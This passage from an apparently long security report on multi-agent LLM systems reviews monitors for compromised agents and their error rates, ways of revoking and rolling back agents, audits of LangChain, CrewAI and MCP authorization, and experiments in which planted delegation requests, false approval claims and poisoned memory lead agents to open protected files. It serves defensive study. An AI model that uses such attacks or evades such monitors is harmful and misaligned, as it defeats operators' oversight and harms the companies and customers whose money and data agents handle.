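A rejected entry can return if a panel of up to 31 reviewers clears it, which raises the upper limit on the overall risk to about 0.9 percent per attempt. But if all eight honest reviewers ran on one model and always made the same mistakes, the chance that they would all approve the entry would be 40 percent. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend using different models, although each community in their live tests used only one model family. None of the 12 poisoned entries they submitted gained general approval.

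The same tests suggest that approval also filters out useful knowledge. Communities of 90 agents built up notes on solving telecom customers' problems. On new problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65 percent without notes, 80 percent with the 48 approved notes and 88 percent with all 71 notes from the unfiltered store. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the last two scores was statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive.

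Fewer entries would need approval if the refund team used the case record only for the history of each complaint and took card numbers and prices from the company's order system.

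## Can an agent be cut off and its actions undone?

Filters on memory will miss some false entries, so an operator will eventually suspect an agent that is already running. Quarantine starts with an alarm. The operator then withdraws the agent's authority, deals with its unfinished actions, finds out what it changed, repairs the damage and decides whether to let it back in.

### Spotting a compromised agent from its messages

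Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, describe a detector that learns only from normal runs, so nobody has to collect examples of attacks. It turns each agent's message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and combines this with averages for the agent's neighbours and for the whole team. During training, the software adds random noise to some vectors, and the detector learns to separate them from the rest. In use, agent i gets the suspicion score

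sᵢ = −(1/N) × [sim(zᵢ, z₁) + … + sim(zᵢ, z_N)]

where z is an agent's combined vector, N is the number of agents, and sim measures how similar two vectors are. The agent that least resembles the others gets the highest score, and BlindGuard blocks its outgoing messages.

Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random compromised agent as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 50 percent. BlindGuard scored 60 to 94 percent, depending on the attack and on how the agents were connected. In one star-shaped team, it cut the attack success rate from 50 to 22 percent. However, the testers always compromised exactly three agents and the detector always flagged three, whereas a company would not know how many agents were compromised. When Miao and colleagues used a fixed score threshold instead, some results hardly changed, but in others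 attack success was about 6 percentage points higher.

A later study, *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), found many more errors when it tested BlindGuard against attacks written to resemble ordinary messages. When agents worked in synchronised rounds, BlindGuard caught about 60 percent of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 30 to 35 percent of honest ones. When agents worked at their own pace, as they do in many real systems, it caught 37 to 42 percent of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 52 to 56 percent of honest ones, so an honest agent was more likely to be flagged than a compromised one.

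Those tests were used to promote a rival detector, AcMAS, which compares a model's internal activations with their average in normal runs. AcMAS caught 92 to 95 percent of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 4 to 7 percent of honest ones. It needs access to the model's internals, which a company does not have when it rents a model from a supplier. An attacker who shifts the activations gradually might also evade it, a problem that Xu and colleagues leave open.

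Detectors are also unreliable at catching honest mistakes. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on teams of agents solving escape-room puzzles with known answers, so software could mark every step as right or wrong. The best detector scored an AUC of 88 percent after training on labelled errors, but no detector without such training exceeded 70 percent. In a chain of errors, the first was slightly harder to catch than an isolated error, while the middle ones were easier. An alarm is therefore likely to come after the first error has spread.

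### What a false alarm costs

Suppose the refund team runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, and an attacker hijacks one. A detector that catches 95 percent of hijacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of normal sessions would probably catch the hijacked session, but it would also flag about 50 normal ones. Only about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. Benchmarks don't show this problem because a large share of their agents are compromised, up to 40 percent in the AcMAS tests.

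A false alarm does more harm when no other agent can do the suspended agent's job. In BlindGuard's tests without attacks, blocking honest agents lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Those agents all answered the same question and the majority answer won, so losing a few votes had little effect. Xu and colleagues also tested a team of five specialists, each of which did one part of a research question. Under attack, isolating the agents that BlindGuard flagged cut the share of tasks that produced any final answer from 96 to 66 percent.

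Better detection would not remove this drawback. When Xu and colleagues isolated the agents that AcMAS flagged, the agent team finished 68 percent of tasks, compared with 98 percent when the researchers left the flagged agents running and corrected their activations. The refund team has one Payer, so suspending that agent stops all refunds unless a replacement is ready.

The right response also depends on how much damage the agent could do if the alarm is correct. If there is a 2 percent chance that a Payer has been hijacked, and it can lose at most $500, leaving it running costs at most $10 on average. If the Payer could redirect $200,000 of income, the average cost could reach $4,000. The refund team could therefore suspend the payout tool at every alarm, since payout changes are rare, and keep issuing small refunds until somebody has investigated.

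When an enforcement point refuses a call, the refusal can also serve as an alarm. An order agent that tries to change a payout account has probably gone wrong, even if its messages look normal. But a hijacked agent that stays within its limits won't trigger this alarm.

### Withdrawing authority everywhere

BlindGuard cuts off an agent's messages but does not revoke its tools or credentials. A hijacked Payer could no longer mislead the Scribe, but it could still send money. Withdrawing an agent's write authority requires every enforcement point, including the one in front of the bank, to refuse the agent's calls.

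The refusal must also cover the agent's descendants, or the Payer's batch agent will keep issuing refunds. In Amazon's L3M harness, retiring an agent deletes its grant and retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest. The agent's log and work remain, so investigators lose no evidence.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a revocation fails to reach some service. Suppose every token lasts five minutes and the agent has to renew it at a central server. Refusing the next renewal cuts the agent off everywhere within five minutes, even at a service that never received the revocation. The token still needs a limit on calls, because an agent can do a lot in five minutes. But if the central server fails, every honest agent also loses its authority within five minutes.

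Some actions no longer need the agent's credentials. If the Payer has scheduled a transfer for tomorrow, the bank will send it whether or not the Payer still exists. The operator has to cancel such actions separately.

### Stopping an agent or leaving it read-only

Stopping an agent is the safest choice if it holds secrets or might mislead others, but it abandons every unfinished task, including harmless ones. An agent left with read access can finish an investigation, list its unfinished work or answer an operator's questions, although a hijacked agent's account of what it did is unreliable.

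A read-only agent can still act through other agents and leak data in its web requests, so a read-only quarantine should also block its messages to agents with write tools and restrict its network access. For the refund team, the simplest option is probably to stop the suspected Payer, keep its log, and give a new agent read access to investigate.

### Holding actions back until a whole task is approved

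Cutting off an agent is much easier if its actions have not yet taken effect. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that treats all the actions in a task as one unit, which they call a semantic transaction. File changes go into a private copy of the workspace, where the agent can see them but nobody else can. Emails, payments and other outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each action depended on. The transaction T may take effect only under three conditions:

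commit(T) ⇒ valid(T) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W)

A task passes Cordon's check only if the task as a whole satisfies the current policy, its outside actions are still waiting, and the system can reverse its local changes. If the task fails, Cordon discards the private copy and cancels the outbox.

For the refund team, this would let the checker see ten separate $90 refunds together before any money moved. If an alarm went off during the task, the operator could discard all ten. In one of Cordon's test cases, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted many files. The private copy showed how many, and Cordon blocked the deletions.

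Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An undefended agent broke the policy in all of them. Imitations of existing defences, such as prompt filters and sandboxes, blocked 14 of the violations, noticed 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon blocked all 45. But the researchers built the test cases themselves, around risks that appear only when several steps are considered together, so the result does not predict how well Cordon would block other kinds of attack.

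| Approval policy | Average seconds per task, including waiting | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 | 1.89 |
| Approve every risky action | 31.4 | 1.36 |
| Reject every risky action | 23.6 | 1.42 |
| Mixed | 31.1 | 1.45 |

Excluding waiting time, tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon. Much of the speedup came from stopping risky tasks early, so ordinary work would probably not speed up as much. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, Cordon did not reduce the share of tasks completed.

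Chen and colleagues also compared ways to reverse local changes after five scripted failures, with three trials of each. Cordon took about 4 milliseconds and left no changes behind, and the task could resume in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, left a median of 73 differences because Git ignores files it isn't tracking, and the task could not resume in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

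Cordon can hold back only actions that pass through it and whose effects it can detect. Delaying an action is also awkward when a later step needs its result. If the Payer must quote the bank's confirmation number in an email, the refund has to go out before the Payer can finish the email, so the company has to approve the task in two parts.

### L3M reviews only what it can neither undo nor limit

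L3M lets many actions take effect immediately. Eisenach and colleagues let an agent use a tool without asking if the harness can undo the tool's effects or if a token has limited in advance what the tool can reach. Other calls go to review.

File edits can be undone because the harness keeps an undo journal, saving a file's old contents in Git's storage before an agent changes it. An operator can then rewind the agent to an earlier turn, which restores every file it has changed with the file-editing tools since then. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a restored file matches the one the agent replaced, assuming that Git returns what it stored. The saved copies last only until Git's routine clean-up deletes them.

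Tools limited by a token also run without review, even if nobody can undo their effects. An agent may publish code to an approved location or fetch pages from an approved website, and rewinding the agent doesn't undo either action. Under the same rule, a refund tool limited to one $40 payment to the original card would need no review. That seems reasonable for a small refund, but the rule would also let an agent send any message to an approved customer.

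In a review, a second model with no tools reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it. This reviewer judges whether the call is safe and may suggest a safer alternative. The agent can then keep the call, withdraw it or switch to the alternative. If the agent keeps a call that the reviewer considers unsafe, the two exchange one more round of arguments by default, and a person decides only if the two still disagree.

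L3M solved about two-thirds as many Terminal-Bench tasks with the freely allowed tools as with an unreviewed shell, but that comparison allows three attempts per task, which makes the gap look smaller. The number of successful attempts fell by almost half, from 34 to 18.

When Eisenach and colleagues had the second model review the shell calls, the agent ran about 90 percent of them as safe, switched to a freely allowed tool in 6 percent of cases, and withdrew the call in 2 percent. Only 2.4 percent ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. The median review took 8.6 seconds, and reviewing increased model calls by about 85 percent and tokens by about 50 percent. The share of tasks solved did not change by more than chance could explain.

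These tests measured the overhead of review but not how well it protects against attacks, because nobody attacked the agents. Eisenach and colleagues warn that a reviewer may approve a bad call if the agent's stated reason leaves out where a value came from. They therefore rely on tokens as the actual boundary and treat review as an extra layer.

### Did the refund go out?

Suppose the harness sends a $40 refund to the bank and crashes before it records the reply. If it logs actions only after they succeed, the log contains no trace of a refund that may have gone through. If it logs them beforehand, the log shows the attempt but not whether the bank acted on it. The harness cannot determine by itself whether the refund went through, because the payment and the record are separate operations on separate machines.

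L3M records each action before starting it. After a crash, the next session can reconstruct the conversation and identify which calls have no result, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must still check those calls with the outside service or retry them in a way that cannot repeat the effect. Cordon similarly resends an action that has left the outbox only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the action for investigation.

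If the bank supports idempotency keys, the harness can resend the refund request with the same key without refunding the customer twice. An ordinary email system usually lacks this protection, so the company must risk either sending a message twice or not sending it at all.

Killing an agent in the middle of a call, like a crash, leaves the operator unsure whether the call took effect. It is usually better to let the current call finish and block the next one, unless the current call is the one that raised the alarm, such as a suspicious payment.

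### Finding and repairing what the agent changed

Ordinary logs often don't show clearly where a problem began. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test on logs from failed multi-agent runs, in which the best of three early methods found the responsible step only 14.2 percent of the time. Shah and Kathrotia argue that logs should record every movement of text between an agent's context, its memory and the outside world, and where the text came from. The refund team could then trace an account number from the payment back to the ticket.

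*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of search. It builds a graph in which each node is one agent's state in one round of conversation, and each link shows that one state influenced another. A small model starts from the most suspicious nodes and explores their neighbours. Another model labels the harmful ones and attributes the harm to a message, a tool, a memory entry or the agent itself. PropGuard repairs each harmful node that was not influenced by another harmful node, for example by removing an instruction from memory, and then reruns everything that depended on the repaired nodes.

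| Type of attack | No defence | Cut out harmful content | Repair the source and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts | 55.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Malicious tool results | 51.7 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Poisoned memory | 53.3 | 85.0 | 93.3 |

*Percentage of tasks in which the team withstood the attack.*

Repair did better than removal in all three cases, probably because removal also discards useful information. But PropGuard repairs messages, memory and answers, not effects outside the system. Rerunning the refund team's work could send the same refunds again, so the rerun needs to use the original idempotency keys or a Payer with its tools switched off.

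Suppose the malicious ticket has led the refund team to do three things.

| Action | Still waiting in an outbox | Already carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Write the attacker's account number in a case note | Discard it | Restore the old note and check entries based on the false one |
| Refund $40 to the attacker | Discard it | Ask the bank to recover the money, which may fail |
| Email a business partner to use the new account | Discard it | Send a correction |

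Even the case note may be hard to restore. If an honest agent has since added a line, restoring the old version would erase that line too. In the proof behind L3M's file undo, a file is restored only if its contents haven't changed since the edit being undone. Otherwise, somebody has to merge the versions. As for the email, the company can only hope its correction arrives before the partner pays the attacker.

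### Letting an agent back in

Some designs never readmit an agent they have cut off. *DART* (2026) describes a system that permanently stops giving tasks to any agent whose recent behaviour looks too abnormal. In a simulation with 19 honest agents and three malicious ones, it removed all three malicious agents and no honest ones. With so few honest agents, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 15 percent. Even at 5 percent a day, a company that never readmitted agents would lose about half of its honest ones in two weeks.

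Permanent exclusion also makes less sense for an agent than for a dishonest employee. If a ticket hijacked the Payer, the problem is the text the Payer has read, and a new Payer running the same model can start without it. L3M can start a copy of an agent from any earlier point in its log, so an operator can choose a point before the ticket arrived. The new agent should get new credentials, since the attacker may have copied the old ones.

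Removing the ticket from the conversation may not stop it from affecting later decisions. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests on models whose servers keep their working state between turns to save computation. In 25 of 63 cases, state left over from a discarded turn changed a later decision, even though that turn's text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the stored state fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly in systems that keep one session open after a rollback, so starting a new session should avoid it.

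The ticket also remains in the company's inbox. A new Payer that runs the same model and receives the same summary will probably make the same mistake, so the operator has to isolate the ticket or block the action it led to before restarting the work.

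## What do current agent frameworks enforce by default?

Refusing a call, revoking a grant or holding back a payment requires code between the model and its tools, and companies that build on an agent framework get most of that code from the framework. Three audits from 2026 found that popular frameworks let developers choose each agent's tools but, by default, run any call the agent makes with them. The frameworks have places for stricter checks, but developers have to add the checks themselves.

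### From the model's output to a running tool

In June, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), the agent framework LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of the three products had code switched on by default that compares a call's actual values with a policy before the tool runs and refuses the call if they don't match.

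When a model calls a tool, LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the values have the right format, and run it. A developer can attach a callback, a function that the framework runs at set moments, but its return value cannot reliably block the call. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and runs it with the model's values. If no such tool exists, the model gets a "not found" message, and the framework doesn't treat the attempt as a security event, even though an operator watching for hijacked agents would want to know about it.

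Stripe's toolkit limits agents more coarsely, through a list of permitted actions and the permissions of the Stripe key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and redirect address as the model supplied them. Mellafe Zuvic audited only public code, so the audit would not have found any further checks on Stripe's servers.

If the refund team ran on one of these frameworks with default settings, the Reader still couldn't issue refunds, but the Payer could enter the account number from the malicious ticket. Mellafe Zuvic describes this as a design choice that leaves the check to the application's developer, not as a security flaw for the suppliers to patch.

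### Eight requirements and four systems

In August, Dantuluri and Sundi, who built the authorization broker, checked LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) against eight requirements. They ran a real LangGraph workflow with a fixed script in place of the model. The script called tools outside its task, and LangGraph ran those calls. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP, they read the specification.

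| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Authority can only narrow at each delegation | No | No |
| A stolen credential is useless to anyone else | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation reaches every enforcement point promptly | No | Partly |
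| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No | No |
| Code outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly |

The marks for MCP are judgments, and three of them differ in a second table in the same paper. That table gives MCP no credit for changing keys or for revocation, but partial credit for logging. The marks for the other three systems are easier to confirm, because anyone can look for the missing checks in the public code. Independent confirmation matters because Dantuluri and Sundi sell a related product and Mellafe Zuvic promotes ScopeGate, so both audits favour the auditors' own remedies.

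Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards and token formats against the same eight requirements, and none met them all. For example, Macaroons and Biscuit tokens can narrow authority but do not change keys automatically. SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs verifiable identities, also handles keys but does not narrow authority. A framework would have to combine several of these to meet all eight requirements.

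### How the Model Context Protocol handles authorization

MCP is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits for building with it. The protocol connects a client, the software on the agent's side, to a server that offers tools. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a connection over the web works as follows.

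1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its authorization server, which issues tokens. It should also list the scopes that the request needs, such as permission to read files.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in a browser, where the user approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token for that one MCP server.
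4. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the server checks it each time.

The strongest protection is that each token is tied to one server. A server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass them on. If an attacker steals the refund team's token for its email server, the payment server won't accept it, but the email server will accept it from anyone.

A token also doesn't show which agent made a call. If all four agents in the refund team share one client, the server receives the same token whether the call comes from the Payer or from a sub-agent the Payer started. The protocol doesn't require the sub-agent's token to grant fewer permissions than the Payer's.

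Authority can also grow during a session. If a call needs a scope that the client lacks, the server refuses and names the missing scope. A client acting for a user should then request a new token. If S is the set of scopes it has requested so far and N is the set the server has just named, it asks for

S′ = S ∪ N

When a client reauthorizes, it requests its old scopes again so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. But this means a client that once needed to change a payout account requests that permission every time, even if it only issues refunds for the rest of the day. In Progent, by contrast, a new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows nothing the old policy didn't.

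A malicious ticket could trigger such a request by leading an agent to call the payout tool. The server refuses the call, which prompts the client to request the payout scope. A person usually still has to approve the request, but this helps only if they question why a refund agent now needs that scope.

The protocol allows stricter checks, but the server's developer has to write them. A server may determine the required scopes from a call's actual values, so the payment server could require a special scope for any account that the finance department hasn't verified.

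Authorization is also optional. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the client should skip it and take credentials from its environment, such as the machine's settings. MCP's partial marks in the audit therefore apply only where someone has set up authorization. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a measurement by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, which found that more than 40 percent offered tools without any authentication. Some of those servers may only retrieve information, such as the weather, so the figure doesn't show how many could change anything. Each of 119 servers that did use OAuth, the standard behind MCP's tokens, had at least one flaw.

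The July revision of MCP made its authorization rules more precise but did not extend them to chains of agents. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements, such as checking which authorization server sent a response and never reusing a client's credentials with a different authorization server. Tabata stresses that none of them introduces a new authorization concept and that companies can apply their existing login and access systems to MCP. This makes adoption easier, but those systems mostly handle applications acting for users, and an agent system also needs rules for agents acting for other agents.

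### Twelve experiments on four frameworks

A code audit can show that a check is missing, but not what an attacker could do as a result. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attacked small systems built with LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*. Every system used GPT-4o-mini, so that differences between the frameworks would not come from the model. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the forbidden effect occurred, such as an agent opening a protected file.

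In the *delegation* experiment, a project summary contained a request, supposedly backed by an administrator, for a protected file. One agent copied the request into a form with fields for the action, the file and the justification, then sent the form to an agent that could read files. In all four frameworks, the second agent opened the file and included the file's secret in its report.

Lazer and colleagues then added a check on whether the first agent had the right to delegate that action. The check removed the action and the file name from the form, and either withheld the file tool or handed the work to an agent without that tool. With the check in place, the attack failed in all four frameworks.

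In the *identity* experiment, an outsider sent a message claiming that a trusted reviewer had approved a request. The receiving agent accepted the claim and created a file it should not have, again in all four frameworks. In the protected version, a separate reviewer examined each request and issued a record of the approved action, file name and request number. A coordinator checked this record before anything ran, so a claim of approval in a message no longer had any effect.

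| Experiment | Without added checks | With added checks |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated request for a protected file | Succeeded in all four | Blocked in all four |
| False claim of a reviewer's approval | Succeeded in all four | Blocked in all four |
| False claims in the current conversation | Repeated in 67 to 93 percent of answers | Not tested |
| False entries in long-term memory | Repeated in 45 to 49 percent of answers | Not tested |

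The attacks in the first two rows were likely to work in every framework because Lazer and colleagues built the unprotected systems to pass requests along without checking them. The results confirm that none of the frameworks adds its own check. The researchers wrote some of the protections themselves, so a developer who installs the same framework doesn't get those automatically. The study reports most outcomes only as success or failure, not how often a repeated attack would work.

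In the *memory* experiments, attackers placed false claims where agents would read them later, and Lazer and colleagues measured how often the agents' answers repeated those claims. Checking the answers did not reliably help. LangChain's agent, which answered directly, repeated false claims from the conversation 78.0 percent of the time. LangGraph's agent, which had a verification step, and AutoGen's, which had a critic, both repeated them about 93 percent of the time. OpenClaw's agent, which also verified its drafts, had the lowest rate at 66.9 percent, but it answered only 61 percent of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the others.

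The figures for long-term memory are harder to interpret, because the agents in that experiment answered only 24 to 33 percent of ordinary questions correctly. All four systems also used the same search software, which returned false entries equally often. Both experiments measured false answers, not actions.

### What the other experiments add

Restricting one agent did not restrict the agents that read its output. In another experiment, an agent without file tools decoded a disguised instruction and passed it to an agent that could create files. The second agent carried out the instruction in LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. In LangChain it also created a file, but a decoding error gave the file the wrong name.

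Some attacks succeeded only because an agent had a tool it didn't need. Lazer and colleagues gave a summarising agent a second tool for reading a secret file, then tried four ways of getting it to use the tool. Three failed in all four frameworks. The fourth presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary, and agents in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw opened it, though none revealed the contents in its answer. A developer could have prevented this in any of the frameworks by leaving the tool off the agent's list. This wouldn't stop the delegation attack, because the second agent needed its file tool for legitimate work.

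In every framework, an agent read a private file by following a reference that had changed after the system approved it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this fault in systems that remember the result of an earlier check.

Several configured protections worked. When planted text led LangChain's agent to request destructive commands, an approval step stopped them before they ran. All four systems kept agents inside their assigned folders, OpenClaw with a sandbox and the others by checking file locations. A filter blocked a command that would have given an outsider control of the machine, but only after the planning agent had passed the request to the agent with shell access. The filter checked the type of command, not whether the planner was allowed to request it.

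GPT-4o-mini is an old and easily misled model. Mellafe Zuvic reports that, in a measurement of 27 models, it attempted the unauthorized action in every trial. Current models would probably fall for fewer of these attacks, so the results are better evidence about the frameworks than about the models companies now use. But if a newer model does make a forbidden call, a framework without a check will still run it. The frameworks also change quickly, and Lazer and colleagues tested an older version of LangGraph than Dantuluri and Sundi did.

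### Checks that developers can add

The frameworks' maintainers can reasonably reply to these audits that their software offers separate tool lists for each agent, approval steps and hooks (functions that run at a set point, such as just before a tool call). Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the frameworks they examined is presented as an authorization system.

LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes an optional component for human approval that compares each tool call with a policy set by the developer and pauses when the policy calls for review. A person can then approve the call, edit it, reject it with feedback or answer the agent directly. LangChain saves the state of the work so the agent can continue later. If the model proposes several calls that need approval, LangChain bundles them into one request. This reduces interruptions, but a reviewer might approve the whole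 bundle after reading only the first item.

CrewAI lets developers write a hook that can read or change a call's actual values, or block the call. With such a hook, the refund team could compare each payout account with the finance department's list, much as ScopeGate would. But according to CrewAI's *Execution Hooks*, only one kind of error in a hook stops the call, and the framework ignores any other. If the finance department's system timed out during the check, the resulting error could let the payment through. To prevent this, a developer could catch every error inside the hook and turn it into the kind that blocks the call.

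Other products have similar hooks. Strands Agents, another framework, gives each pending call a "cancel" setting, which is off unless a hook turns it on. GitHub's kit for building agents also lets developers block calls. One of its examples refuses four named tools, including the shell and the tool for deleting files, and allows everything else. If the refund team copied that pattern and later added a tool for closing customer accounts, the new tool would be allowed until somebody added it to the list.

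Few agent frameworks provide both a policy and a place to enforce it. Microsoft's Agent Framework does so with integrity labels, but these are also optional.

### Are defaults the right test?

A framework's maintainers cannot know which bank accounts a company has verified or how large a refund should be. If the framework refused every call until a developer wrote a policy, many developers would probably write one that allows everything, and the audit would then record a safe default that gave them no protection. A skilled developer can build much better restrictions with LangGraph and CrewAI than a row of "No" suggests.

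Still, people often leave optional protection switched off. Zhou's figures for MCP servers suggest this, as does PocketOS's loss of its database through an account-wide token. Developers may also mistake separate tool lists for full protection, even though the Reader can still influence the Payer.

Before loading a tool that moves money or deletes data, a framework could require the developer either to attach a rule or to state explicitly that the tool may run unchecked. The developer could still choose badly, but an auditor could search for every tool allowed to run unchecked. MCP similarly treats a tool without labels as destructive.

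The three audits also provide little information about the quality of the checks developers can add. CrewAI's hooks let a call proceed after most errors, and GitHub's example permits any tool that nobody has listed, so a team that adds checks may still have a gap it doesn't know about. A company choosing a framework would learn more by testing whether a check receives every call with its actual values, including calls from sub-agents, and what happens when the check crashes.

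### What official and industry guidance asks for

Official guidance goes well beyond the defaults. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend narrowing authority at each delegation and checking authorization at every privileged action. The check should confirm that the request still has the approval of the person or organisation behind it, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. They add that an earlier agent's output is not proof of authorization. Applying that principle would have stopped both the delegation attack and the false approval in Lazer and colleagues' experiments.

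Reid and colleagues also recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text, to reduce misunderstandings. Forms prevent some errors, such as a booking agent guessing which airport a traveller is leaving from. But in the delegation attack, the malicious request arrived in such a form. Fixed fields make a request easier to check, but someone still has to write the code that checks it.

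The *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework* from FINOS, a bank-backed open-source foundation, is more prescriptive. It states that each agent must have only the tools, endpoints and scopes its registered purpose requires. The system must enforce those permissions when a call runs, and must not expand them during a session without explicit reauthorization. Expanding scopes in MCP can satisfy the last rule because the client must return to the authorization server, but this does not ensure that anyone considers the request carefully.

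| What the guidance asks for | Typical default | What a developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tools each agent needs (FINOS) | The developer chooses the tools, with no check on whether the agent needs them | Shorter tool lists |
| A check at every privileged action (Reid and colleagues) | The tool's name and the format of its values | Hooks, approvals or a separate policy program |
| Less authority at each delegation (Reid and colleagues) | No narrowing | Capability tokens or a broker |
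| No unapproved growth in permissions (FINOS) | MCP clients request extra scopes when a server refuses a call | Human review of each added scope |
| Revocation that interrupts a running task (Reid and colleagues) | None in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen | A check for revoked grants before each call |

The best-known industry list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, describes risks more than remedies. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released it in December 2025. Tool misuse is second on the list, and abuse of identities and privileges is third. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises the third entry as weak limits and dynamic delegation, which let agents gain privileges through stored credentials or inherited roles. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* highlights the list's principle of "least agency", which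 extends least privilege from what an agent may access to how much it may do on its own.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 sets of guidance against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, covering 65.3 percent of them. The ranking is only a rough guide, because a language model drafted the list of threats, which experts then reviewed. Nguyen and colleagues also state that no guidance covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3 percent overall. The score measures whether a document discusses a threat, not whether following its advice would stop an attack.

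None of this guidance requires frameworks to change their defaults. Reid and colleagues present their controls as options because an agent that sorts documents needs fewer controls than one that moves money. In consultations with Australian industry in mid-2026, they also found that few companies were deliberately connecting agents to one another. In customer service, one agent typically hands a request to another and stops, so often only one is active at a time. The main exception was software development, where commercial coding agents already start their own workers and run them in parallel.

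## Do the permission modes of coding agents limit what the agents can bring about?

The coding agents that already start their own workers have permission modes, settings that determine what an agent may do without asking. Some of these modes have misleading names that don't reflect how much the agent can change. The open-source agent OpenCode can bring about as much in its Plan mode as in its ordinary Build mode. By contrast, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, loses most of its powers in its own Plan mode.

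*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) showed this by listing 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and working out who has to take part for each to happen. (This is not the Chen who built Cordon.) It compared 13 configurations of OpenCode, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex.

### Measuring outcomes instead of settings

An outcome is a result that can be tested for completion, whichever tool produces it. For example, a login credential has been replaced only if the new one works and the old one has stopped working. A permission setting usually restricts one tool, but an agent often has several ways to get the same result. If a mode switches off the file-editing tool but leaves the shell available, the agent can still edit the file with a shell command.

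For each outcome, Chen and colleagues look for *minimal sufficient coalitions*, which are groups of principals that can produce the outcome together but could not if any member dropped out. For example, if the refund team's Payer needs the finance manager's approval to change the payout account, the coalition is the Payer and the manager. If the Payer needs no approval, the coalition is the Payer alone, even if the manager is watching.

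Agents start and stop while a system runs, so the method collects the minimal coalitions from every state that a configuration allows. The number of principals that an outcome x requires, m(x), is the size of the smallest of these coalitions.

*System authority* is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can reach at all:

v = reachable outcomes / all outcomes

*Authority separation* is the number of principals who must take part, averaged over the reachable outcomes:

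m̄ = sum of m(x) over reachable outcomes / number of reachable outcomes

*Principal authority* is how much one principal p can do. If d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for x that includes p, and there are n outcomes, then

a(p) = [1/d(p, x₁) + … + 1/d(p, xₙ)] / n

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, 1/2 for one that needs a partner, and 0 if it belongs to no minimal coalition. For the refund team, a list of four outcomes might look like this.

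| Outcome | Who must take part | m(x) | Payer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | Payer | 1 | 1 |
| Change the payout account | Payer and finance manager | 2 | 1/2 |
| Edit the case record | Scribe | 1 | 0 |
| Delete a customer's record | Nobody can do it | None | 0 |

The team can reach three of the four outcomes, so its system authority is 0.75. Its authority separation is (1 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.33, and the Payer's authority is (1 + 1/2) / 4 = 0.375.

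### Codex with and without a reviewer

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox limits what a command can reach. By default, a command can write only in the project folder and cannot access the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for permission. In the mode that Chen and colleagues call Ask, the user answers these requests. In Auto, a second model called the Guardian answers them, a change OpenAI describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Full Access removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

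In Ask mode, the assistant (the main agent) can produce 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval. That makes 597 reachable outcomes, and

m̄ = (318 + 2 × 279) / 597 = 1.467

a(assistant) = (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764

a(user) = (279/2) / 599 = 0.233

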